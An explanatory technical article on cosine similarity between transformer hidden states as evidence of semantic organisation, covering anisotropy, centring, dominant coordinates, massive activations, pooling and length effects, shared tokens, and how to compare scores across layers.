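# Cosine similarity between transformer hidden states as evidence of how models organise meaning

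## What are hidden states, and what does it mean for two of them to be close?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each piece of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector over many steps, then uses the result to predict what comes next. To study how a transformer handles meaning, researchers often take two inputs that share a meaning but differ in form, such as a sentence and its translation or a picture and its caption, and measure how close their internal vectors are at each step. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The similarity tends to be highest in the middle of the network, and researchers often take this as evidence that the model organises its inputs by meaning there, regardless of language or medium.

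### How a transformer turns text into hidden states

Text first goes through a tokeniser, a program that cuts it into tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, and the model stores one vector, the token's embedding, for each entry. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, trace the computation from there. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so the vector at one position after layer $\ell$ is

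$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}.$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues called this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A hidden state is the value of the running total at one token position after one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which uses the Llama architecture, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 hidden states, plus the ten initial embeddings. GPT-3 had 96 layers, and hidden states in large models can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

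Because each layer adds to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer actively cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A hidden state halfway up the stack can therefore still contain much of the original token's embedding, along with information about the sentence that the layers have since added. Two states may be close because of any of these components, and a single similarity score combines them all.

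At each layer, a sentence has one hidden state per token. Its translation usually has a different number of tokens, so comparing whole sentences requires reducing each one to a single vector. In models that generate text from left to right, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so only the last token's state can depend on the entire input. Some researchers use that state, while others use pooling, which combines the states of many tokens into one vector. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of multilingual models, averages the states of all tokens in a prompt.

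After the last layer the model has to turn a vector back into a word. For this it holds a second vector for every token in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector. The model normalises the final hidden state and takes its dot product with each unembedding vector, that is, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Each dot product is one token's score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

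$$P(\text{token } y) \propto \exp(h \cdot u_y),$$

where $h$ is the normalised final state and $u_y$ the unembedding vector of token $y$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats hidden states and unembedding vectors as belonging to two separate spaces, linked only by this dot product. They have the same number of coordinates, which makes it easy to forget that they do different jobs.

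### What cosine similarity registers

The cosine similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert \, \lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For $a = (1, 2, 2)$ and $b = (2, 1, 2)$, the dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length 3, because its squared entries add up to 9. The cosine is therefore 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

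Doubling $b$ to $(4, 2, 4)$ doubles both the dot product and the length of $b$, so the cosine stays at 8/9. Cosine similarity ignores length. This is a defensible choice for hidden states, since modern transformers rescale a state to a standard size before passing it to each block, so two states that point the same way give the block the same input. But length still matters, because the next update is added to the unscaled state, and the same update changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one.

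The choice of origin is a bigger problem. Adding 10 to every coordinate of $a$ and $b$ gives $(11, 12, 12)$ and $(12, 11, 12)$, whose cosine is 408/409, or 0.998. Subtracting $(1, 1, 2)$ from the original pair instead gives $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$, whose cosine is exactly 0. The distance between the two points is the same in all three cases, and only the origin has moved. If every hidden state in a layer contains the same large component whatever the input, that component pushes all the cosines up, as adding 10 did, and carries no information about which input the model received. This happens in practice and is called anisotropy. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that the standard remedy is centring, which means subtracting the layer's average state from every state before comparing them. After centring, a shift that affects all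 states equally no longer changes the cosine.

Yao and colleagues list rotations and uniform rescalings as the changes that preserve cosines. This suits the residual stream fairly well, because one can rotate the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, without altering the model's behaviour. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary, and the cosine does not depend on it.

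Stretching the space unevenly changes the cosine similarity between hidden states. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the hidden vectors of a small digit-recognition network by an invertible matrix and corrected the next layer's weights to compensate. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The average overlap between each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change was 0.72, counted as shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list. The same method does not work exactly in a transformer's residual stream, because the rescaling before each block depends on the state's length. A stretch changes the lengths of different states by different factors, and no fixed correction to the weights can undo that. Cain's point still applies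 to transformers, though, because cosine gives every direction equal weight and the later layers might not.

### Which vectors does a study compare?

Papers on this subject report that representations are "similar", "close" or "aligned", and they use these words for at least three different comparisons.

One comparison is between the hidden states of two inputs in the same model at the same layer. These vectors share a coordinate system, so they can be compared directly. A high cosine between the hidden states of an English sentence and its Chinese translation means that the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

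Another comparison is between a hidden state and the unembedding vector of a word. Statements such as "the model's state is close to the English word for *write*" rest on this comparison, which researchers usually make with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output step to an intermediate state. Closeness here concerns which token the state would favour as output, which can differ from what the input means. The choice of origin matters even more here than before. Adding one constant vector $c$ to every unembedding vector $u_y$ changes each token's score by the same amount, $h \cdot c$, which softmax cancels. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks this numerically by combining such shifts with changes of coordinates in 100 random variants of an output layer, and the probabilities agreed to within rounding error. The cosines between states and unembedding vectors can still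 change, because adding $c$ changes the length and direction of every $u_y$. The angle between a state and a word can therefore differ between two descriptions of the same model.

The remaining comparison is between whole patterns of similarity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of vectors by a table of the similarities between its members, then measures how alike two such tables are. The two sets can come from different models, such as one trained on images and one on text, because the method never directly compares vectors across the two sets. It checks whether two pictures that are neighbours in the image model have captions that are neighbours in the language model. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) fills the table with cosines and scores the match by mutual nearest neighbours, the share of each item's nearest neighbours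 that the two sets have in common.

Two languages can have the same pattern of similarities among their states even when no state in one is close to any state in the other. This would happen in a model that stored English sentences in the first half of its coordinates, with zeros in the second half, and stored their Chinese translations as the same numbers in the second half, with zeros in the first. The cosines among the English states would match those among the Chinese states, but the cosine between any English state and any Chinese state would be 0. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this arrangement in its theoretical model, where two languages occupy separate blocks of coordinates but share a neighbourhood structure. In that paper, "similarity" means shared neighbourhoods and "alignment" means shared coordinates.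 The practical test for alignment is whether a simple readout fitted to states from one language works on states from the other without refitting. Huh and colleagues, however, use "representational alignment" to mean shared neighbourhoods, so readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

### Organisation by meaning as a testable claim

The claim that a model organises its inputs by meaning becomes testable once we specify which pairs should be closer than which other pairs. The choice of comparison pairs determines how strict the test is. *LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for finding answers to questions across languages, defines two levels of alignment. Under weak alignment, an item's nearest neighbour among all the items in another language is the one most relevant to it in meaning. Strong alignment requires every relevant item to be closer than every irrelevant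 one, including irrelevant items in the same language. A model that clusters all the English sentences in one place and all the Chinese sentences in another can pass the weak test but fails the strong one. Roy and colleagues also mention a stricter condition, that nobody could recover the original language from the vector.

The best-known claim about transformers in this area is the semantic hub hypothesis, from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The name comes from a neuroscience model that *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* describes, in which brain regions for sight, sound, speech and so on are the "spokes" and a central "hub" fuses their information into concepts. According to the hypothesis, a language model learns one shared space for all the types of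 data it handles, such as different languages, code, images and audio, and places inputs with similar meanings near one another in it. The rival possibility is that the model divides its space into separate regions, one for each data type, and processes each type on its own. In symbols, let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be two inputs of different types with the same meaning, let $u_2$ be an unrelated input of the same type as $w_2$, and let $M$ stand for the model's internal representation. The hypothesis predicts

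$$\text{sim}\big(M(w_1), M(w_2)\big) > \text{sim}\big(M(w_1), M(u_2)\big).$$

A matched pair should be more similar than a mismatched pair of the same two types. The experimenters use the hidden state at the last token position of a given layer for $M$, and the cosine for sim. A second part of the hypothesis is that when one language dominates the training data, the intermediate state should be closer to the continuation in that language than to the same continuation in the input language.

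Wu and colleagues test an inequality rather than whether the cosine is high because, they say, absolute similarities are hard to interpret in spaces of many dimensions. If hidden states of 4,096 numbers pointed in random directions, the cosine between two of them would average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/64, about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 would be extremely unlikely. But if all the states share a large common component, even a cosine of 0.9 may be ordinary. No fixed threshold separates "close" from "not close", so a score needs to be compared with the scores of unrelated inputs at the same layer. Taking $u_2$ from the same type as $w_2$ also keeps the comparison fair, since any general difference between Chinese and English text affects both sides.

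The inequality never compares a translation with an unrelated sentence in the original language, so it cannot establish strong alignment. Suppose an English sentence has a cosine of 0.6 with its Chinese translation, 0.5 with an unrelated Chinese sentence and 0.8 with an unrelated English one. The inequality holds, but the model still groups these sentences by language first and by meaning second. Averaged over many pairs, as in the experiments, the inequality is weaker even than weak alignment: a translation can be much closer to the English sentence than the average Chinese sentence is, while dozens of individual Chinese sentences are closer still. A positive result would rule out a model in which the two types of data occupy regions with no correspondence of meaning between them, but it would not show that meaning alone determines position in the space.

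### The usual layer profile

A layer profile plots a similarity score against layer number. In the simplest version, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand matched pairs through the model, computes the cosine for each pair at each layer, and averages the cosines at each layer. The curve that Doshi and colleagues try to explain starts low near the input, rises in the middle layers and falls near the output. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) describes a rise to a plateau and a late decline. It also reports that the starting values vary, perhaps because the earliest states are sensitive to how the tokeniser splits each text.

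The common interpretation divides the network into three stretches. Early layers process the words of a particular language, middle layers work on their meaning, and late layers prepare the next token, which must again belong to a particular language. Wu and colleagues describe the model's computation this way. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the gap in similarity between translated and unrelated sentence pairs. The gap is widest in the middle layers, so sentences with similar meanings probably share a space there. According to Doshi and colleagues, the middle layers also carry details of the language the model is writing in, because it needs them to predict the next word, so even the peak similarity should stay below a perfect match.

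The interpretation is plausible and fits what a transformer has to do. But a curve showing only matched pairs would have the same shape if all cosines in the model, including those between unrelated sentences, rose in the middle layers and fell at the end.

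## Why can two unrelated inputs have a high cosine similarity?

One reason is anisotropy, the large component that the hidden states of a layer often have in common. To see how much it raises the scores, write each state as

$$h_i = \mu + d_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the layer's average state over many inputs and $d_i$ is whatever sets state $i$ apart. Suppose $\mu = (10, 0, 0)$ and take the three states $(10, 1, 0)$, $(10, 0, 1)$ and $(10, -1, 0)$. Each has length $\sqrt{101}$. The first and second have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.990, and the first and third have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.980. All three inputs look nearly identical. Removing $\mu$ leaves $(0, 1, 0)$, $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, -1, 0)$, and now the first and second have a cosine of 0, while the first and third have a cosine of −1. The raw scores had squeezed the whole difference between "unrelated" and "opposite" into one hundredth of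 the scale.

If the differences $d_i$ all have length $\delta$ and lie at right angles to $\mu$ and to each other, the cosine between two states is

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \delta^2} = \frac{1}{1 + (\delta/\lVert\mu\rVert)^2}.$$

The cosine similarity of two unrelated inputs depends on how widely the hidden states spread around their centre compared with how far that centre is from the origin. If the two distances are equal, the similarity is 0.5. If the spread is half the centre's distance from the origin, the similarity is 0.8.

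### How large the shared vector is

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) showed that trained language models are anisotropic to this degree. The study measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different sentences in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until almost any two words had a cosine near 1 in the last layer. In Ethayarajh's example, two uses of the same word have a cosine of 0.95 while random words average 0.99. The two uses are therefore less alike than random words are, although 0.95 on its own would suggest that context hardly affects the word's state. To correct for this, Ethayarajh subtracted the random-word average at each layer from the scores.

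*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures the offset and the scatter separately in GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2. It averages all the states of each of the 1,000 most common tokens. The offset is the distance from the origin to the centre of these averages, and the scatter is the distance from that centre to a typical average. The last column below applies the formula above to the ratios of these two distances.

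| Model and layer | Offset of the centre | Mean distance from the centre | Ratio | Implied cosine of unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, input | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2, layer 7 | 51.4 | 55.8 | 1.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2, layer 14 | 114.5 | 72.3 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
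| Gemma-2, layer 26 (last) | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The implied cosines are rough, and individual states should have lower ones, because averaging over a token's many contexts removes some of the scatter. Still, the GPT-2 values are close to what Ethayarajh found. In Gemma-2, the implied cosine between unrelated items rises from 0.10 at the input to 0.72 in the middle of the network. Anyone who plotted only the cosines between translations would see at least as large a rise, and could mistake it for evidence that the model sorts its inputs by meaning.

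Cosine similarity can also be high between whole inputs chosen at random. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, averaged the hidden states of each program in a large collection and compared 10,000 random pairs. Depending on the layer, the mean cosine was between 0.74 and 0.97 in CodeLlama-7B and between 0.84 and 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In StarEncoder, a smaller model, it was at least 0.94 at every layer. States taken from the last token alone can be just as similar. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic groups, the median cosine between the last-token states of different groups was 0.90 at layer 17. Some of that similarity may reflect similar meaning, since all these inputs concern the same subject.

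Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that training repeatedly lowers the scores of tokens that do not come next, and nearly all these updates push the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vocabulary vectors are spread almost evenly around their own centre, and that earlier work traced the shift of this centre to Adam, the usual training algorithm. But this result is about vocabulary vectors, and it does not fully account for hidden states. In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) tested models that read characters or bytes, for which rare tokens should hardly matter, and found strong anisotropy in at least some layers of each. They also found it in every layer of the speech models they tested and in most of the vision transformers, though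 one of these, MiT, had none. In several speech and vision models, the average cosine did not track the length of the average state, so a shared offset cannot fully explain the similarity there. Even a transformer block with untrained weights produced outputs slightly more alike than its inputs, so at least some of the similarity comes from the architecture rather than from anything the model has learned about meaning.

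### A few coordinates can decide the score

In many models a handful of coordinates hold most of the shared vector. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so one can work out how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the last layer of GPT-2, one coordinate out of 768 supplied 76% of the average cosine, and three together supplied 97%. In layer 11 of another model, XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6%. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest share was about 3%.

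A large coordinate distorts cosine similarity more when it varies from token to token, because it then changes which pairs look close, whereas a constant one adds about the same amount to every score. Suppose three states, after centring, are $(5, 1, 0)$, $(5, 0, 1)$ and $(-5, 1, 0)$. The first two have a cosine of 0.96, though they agree only on the first coordinate. The first and third have a cosine of −0.92, even though their other two coordinates are identical.

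Timkey and van Schijndel checked for this by deleting the dominant coordinates, recomputing all the cosines and measuring how much of the variation in the original scores the new scores explained. In layer 11 of BERT, the new scores explained only 4.6% after one coordinate was deleted. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. In these layers, the ranking of pairs by similarity had therefore depended almost entirely on a few coordinates.

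To test whether models rely on the coordinates that dominate the cosine, Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The dominant coordinates did not have the largest effect on the predictions. Their values varied with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, so two hidden states could have a high cosine similarity because both belonged to commas. Rescaling each coordinate to the same spread stops these coordinates from dominating, and the cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

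Newer models have such coordinates too. Adler and colleagues counted the coordinates whose typical size was more than 15 times the layer's median in at least one layer, and found 10 of 768 in GPT-2, 14 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B.

### Massive activations and the first token

In current models the most extreme values, called massive activations, occur in only a few tokens. They are usually defined as a few numbers, typically fewer than ten among all the hidden states of an input, that are each a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026). The affected token is usually the first. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B this token's hidden state is about as long as the other tokens' states until the feed-forward block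 in layer 7 makes it hundreds or even thousands of times longer. It stays that long through the middle layers, and it points in nearly the same direction whatever the text is. They found a layer with the same effect in models of several sizes and families. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced this increase to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward block. In six models from four families, the massive activations appear when that coordinate passes a certain value.

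Suppose we mean-pool a sentence in which the first token's state has length 500 and the other 20 tokens have states of length 1. The sum of those 20 states has length at most 20, so it can turn the average at most 2.3 degrees away from the first token's direction. Two such averages are at most 4.6 degrees apart, so their cosine is above 0.996 for any two texts.

Including the first token in the averages could by itself produce the whole of the usual layer profile. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) compared six models layer by layer and found that when the first token's state becomes massive, the states of an input collectively collapse towards a few directions, then spread out again in later layers. Raw cosines between averages that include the first token should therefore rise sharply in the early layers, stay near 1 through the middle of the network and fall towards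 the output, for random pairs as much as for translations.

Leaving out the first token is an obvious precaution, but that token differs between models. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), Llama and Mistral models place a special start marker before every text, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. In Qwen3-4B the massive state therefore belongs to the first token of the text itself, and dropping special markers does not remove it. Other tokens can be affected too. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) describes an input to a Llama-based speech recogniser in which tokens 20 and 21 had states in almost exactly the same direction as the start marker's. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B the states of ordinary tokens gradually turn towards the first token's direction as they pass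 through the layers. Comparing last-token states avoids the massive state but still includes some of this shared drift.

### Last-token states and averages

Only the last token's state can contain information from the whole input, but training has shaped that state for predicting what comes next. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) tested next-token prediction on a collection of simple stories. Predictors that used the last token's state had the correct token among their top ten guesses 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 38% to 61% for mean pooling, which averages all the states. Two last-token states may therefore be close because similar text is likely to follow. For example, two inputs about unrelated topics that both end in a full stop are both likely to be followed by the start of a new sentence.

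An average covers the whole text, but it includes the states of early tokens, which can't attend to later ones. To compensate, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) gives later tokens more weight. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) puts each program into the prompt twice and averages only over the second copy, where every token can attend to the complete first copy. No pooling method is best in every case. On a similarity task in *Pool Me Wisely*, a weighted average scored 0.673 with Llama3-8B and a learned combination of the states scored 0.496, but with GPT-2 the learned combination scored higher, at 0.677 against 0.568.

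### How length changes an average

Averaging also makes the cosine depend on the length of the inputs. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive this effect from a simple model in which every token's state is the shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The expected squared length of the noise is $\sigma^2 d$.

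Averaging $m$ tokens leaves $\mu$ as it was, but the noise partly cancels and its squared length falls to $\sigma^2 d/m$. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the leftover noise is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ and to the leftover noise of any other text. The dot product of two averages is therefore about $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Their squared lengths are about $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d/m$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the second text. With $r = \sigma^2 d/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, the ratio of noise energy to shared energy, the expected cosine is

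$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + r/m)(1 + r/n)}}.$$

Mitra and Kumar ran a simulation with random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, $\sigma = 1$ and a shared vector of length 10, which makes $r$ about 41. The expected cosine is 1/42, or 0.02, between two single tokens and 1/1.41, or 0.71, between two averages of 100 tokens each. If one of the averages covers only 30 tokens, it is 0.55. The vectors have no content, but a shared component too small to notice in single tokens dominates the averages.

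The formula applies to unrelated texts, but real text violates its assumptions. The tokens of a sentence share a topic, so their states contain a component specific to that sentence, which averaging preserves just as it preserves $\mu$. The cosine between the averages of two long unrelated texts would therefore level off below 1. Averaging would raise the cosine between translations, since it removes word-level noise that hides their resemblance.

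Mitra and Kumar tested for the effect in real models using 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem they computed "Python proximity", the average similarity of the Python solution to the other three minus the average similarity among those three. They also computed the length ratio, the token count of the shortest solution divided by that of the longest. In four code models, the length ratio explained 52% to 75% of the variance in Python proximity between problems. Adding syntax tree depth and the share of tokens the programs had in common raised this by at most one percentage point. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for English and French and 33% for English and German. Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing cosine similarity with CKA, which compares patterns of similarity.

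These correlations are strong, but Mitra and Kumar draw the wrong conclusion from them. They argue that Python seems close to other programming languages because Python programs are short, and that English seems close to other languages for the same reason. Their formula implies that shortness makes a language seem farther from the others. If the Python solution has 30 tokens and the others have 100, Python scores 0.55 with each of the others, which score 0.71 with one another, so Python proximity is −0.16.

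Their regression agrees with the formula. The Python solution is usually the shortest of the four, so a length ratio near 1 means that it is about as long as the others. The coefficient on the ratio is positive in all four models, so Python proximity falls as the Python solution gets shorter relative to the others. If length distorts Python's position at all, correcting for it should move Python closer to the other languages.

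The length ratio is also an odd variable to use, because the formula does not depend on it alone. Lengths of 30 and 100 give a cosine of 0.55, while lengths of 100 and 333 give 0.79, although the ratio is the same. Contrary to what Mitra and Kumar say, the effect does not grow with anisotropy, because a more anisotropic model has more shared energy and hence a smaller $r$. In the middle layers of GPT-2, where random words have a cosine of about 0.6, $r$ is about 0.67. The formula then gives 0.993 for two texts of 100 tokens and 0.986 for texts of 100 and 30 tokens. A difference of less than 0.01 could explain most of the variance in the cosines only if little else affected them.

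So something besides independent noise probably affects similarity in real models. Diera and colleagues computed one average vector for each of eleven programming languages, using a collection in which solutions average about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. The more two languages differed in solution length, the lower their similarity tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.49 in magnitude. Averaging over hundreds of programs per language removes almost all the token noise, so the formula would predict no effect of length.

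Massive activations could explain the pattern. The first token makes up a larger share of the average over a short text than over a long one, so averages over short texts point more towards the first token's direction and averages over long texts point more towards that of ordinary tokens. Texts of equal length mix these directions in the same proportion, which would make their averages more similar. The coordinates that vary with position could have a similar effect, because only long texts contain late positions. Alternatively, the pattern may arise because terse languages differ from wordy ones in style, which a correlation across eleven languages cannot rule out. Diera and colleagues dealt with differences in length by comparing only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

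### Which published results the length effect touches

Mitra and Kumar criticise two well-known papers on whether language models use English internally. Neither paper relies on mean-pooled cosine similarity, although Mitra and Kumar state that both do.

The length of the averaged text is not a weakness of two studies of whether language models work in English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 models prompts with one obvious next word, such as the Chinese for "flower". They applied the logit lens to the state of the last prompt token and compared the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent at each layer. The only cosines they use are between that state and the unembedding vectors, to measure how much of the state lies in the directions that affect token scores. They never average over the tokens of a sentence or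 compare a sentence with its translation. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the logit lens and two kinds of intervention in the model. The only cosines they report are between steering vectors, which they add to hidden states to push the output towards a topic or a language.

The warning does apply to studies that compare raw averages. *LinguaMap*, for example, averages over every token of the prompt and describes the resulting cosine as robust even when languages split the same text into very different numbers of tokens. The derivation doesn't support that claim, and the correlations in code models are evidence against it. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) also averages over tokens, but it reports the cosine between random English and Finnish sentences alongside the cosine between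 translations. Length affects both figures, so comparing them removes much of its effect.

### Shared words, names and templates

Two inputs can also have a high cosine similarity because they share tokens. A shared token starts with the same embedding in both texts, and the residual stream may carry part of that embedding through many layers. English and French news reports of the same event will both contain the names of the people involved, the year and any figures. A model that only matched identical strings would give such a pair a higher score than two unrelated reports.

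*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression over 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Pairs with the same spelling had a cosine 0.056 higher than pairs of different words, after allowing for frequency, number of senses and part of speech. Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine by about 0.01, so a word a thousand times as common as another would score about 0.1 lower. Where anisotropy compresses all the scores into a narrow band, an effect of 0.056 can be as large as the difference between related and unrelated inputs.

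Comparing matched with mismatched pairs controls for some kinds of overlap but not others. All Chinese texts share a script and punctuation, which raise the score of an unrelated Chinese sentence as much as that of the right translation. Researchers take the gap between matched and mismatched pairs as evidence of shared meaning, but names and numbers also widen it, because they recur in the translation and usually not in a random sentence. Mitra and Kumar's data is an extreme case, since they kept only sentence pairs with at least three tokens in common.

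The same problem affects comparisons with individual words. The Dutch word for water is "water", so when it appears in an intermediate layer, nobody can tell whether the model is using English as an intermediate step. Schut and colleagues mark such words separately in their results. Wendler and colleagues removed every word that began with the same token as its English translation, leaving 104 German words and 56 French ones. They treated Chinese, with 139 words, as the cleanest case.

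Prompt templates add identical content to every input. If every input opens with the same instruction, the instruction's tokens have exactly the same states in every run, since they cannot attend to the text that follows. Suppose the instruction and the text each have 20 tokens, and the instruction's average state is as long as the text's but perpendicular to it. If two texts have nothing in common, so that their average states are also perpendicular to each other, averaging over all 40 tokens still gives the two inputs a cosine of 0.5. *Parallel-SFT* avoids this by averaging only over the program's tokens. If the template comes after the text, every input ends with the same token, so studies that use last-token states compare states that all start from the same embedding.

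### Whether the cosine itself is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, which is that cosines can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. They study matrix factorisation, a method that many recommender systems use. It gives every user and every item a vector, and trains these vectors so that the dot product of a user vector and an item vector predicts whether the user will choose the item. Doubling the first coordinate of every user vector and halving the first coordinate of every item vector changes the cosines between items, but leaves the dot products and therefore the predictions the same. The same holds for any such rescaling, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one rescaling makes the cosine between every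 two different items exactly 0.

This freedom to rescale depends on how training penalises large numbers. Steck and colleagues show that a penalty on the product of the two sets of vectors leaves the scaling open, while a penalty on each set separately, which resembles the weight decay common in deep learning, determines the cosines. They point out that nobody knows whether the resulting scaling is the best one for measuring meaning.

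They expect similar problems in deep models but prove nothing about transformers. Their exact result does not carry over to the cosine between two hidden states, because the rescaling before each transformer block means that no fixed change of weights can exactly undo a stretching of the residual stream. However, training choices, such as the type of penalty, can still affect the cosines at every layer for reasons unrelated to meaning.

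The result does apply to the last step of the model, which takes dot products between the final hidden state and the unembedding vectors. Many transformers first multiply each coordinate of the normalised final state by a learned number, its gain. Doubling one gain and halving the same coordinate in every unembedding vector leaves all the token scores unchanged, but it changes the cosines between unembedding vectors, and between those vectors and hidden states. Models that use the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens can't be rescaled this way, because the change would also alter their input.

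Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the ambiguity disappears if training is suited to cosine similarity and all the vectors have length 1. Transformers only partly meet the length condition, because normalisation gives every hidden state the same length before the gain is applied but leaves the unembedding vectors unchanged. Wendler and colleagues found that the unembedding vectors' lengths in the largest Llama-2 model averaged 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Steck and colleagues' objection therefore applies more strongly to the angle between a state and a word's unembedding vector than to the angle between the states of two sentences.

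## How are similarity scores made comparable across layers?

Comparing raw cosines from two layers is misleading because the layers do not share a scale. The shared vector and the spread of the states around it both change with depth, and together they determine the cosine of unrelated inputs. In Gemma-2, that cosine rises from about 0.10 at the input to 0.72 in the middle layers, on the estimate given earlier. The lengths of the states also change, so an average over tokens can weight the tokens differently at layer 5 than at layer 20.

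*LinguaMap* compares raw averages layer by layer to find where two languages begin to diverge. This can mislead, as the English and Finnish models in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* show. In these 24-layer models, the average cosine between translations rises between layers 4 and 6, stays high, and drops sharply after layer 22, but the average cosine between random English and Finnish sentences follows the same pattern.

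### Five scores for the same two layers

Let $c$ be the average cosine of matched pairs at a given layer, $b$ the baseline, and $s$ the standard deviation of the cosines of mismatched pairs. Suppose layer A has $c = 0.95$, $b = 0.90$ and $s = 0.02$, while layer B has $c = 0.60$, $b = 0.40$ and $s = 0.10$.

| Score | Formula | Layer A | Layer B | Higher layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | $c$ | 0.95 | 0.60 | A |
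| Difference | $c - b$ | 0.05 | 0.20 | B |
| Ratio | $c / b$ | 1.06 | 1.50 | B |
| Share of the remaining room | $(c - b)/(1 - b)$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | A |
| z-score | $(c - b)/s$ | 2.5 | 2.0 | A |

Two researchers with identical measurements could therefore name different layers as the "most semantic". To choose between the scores, we need to know the assumptions behind each one.

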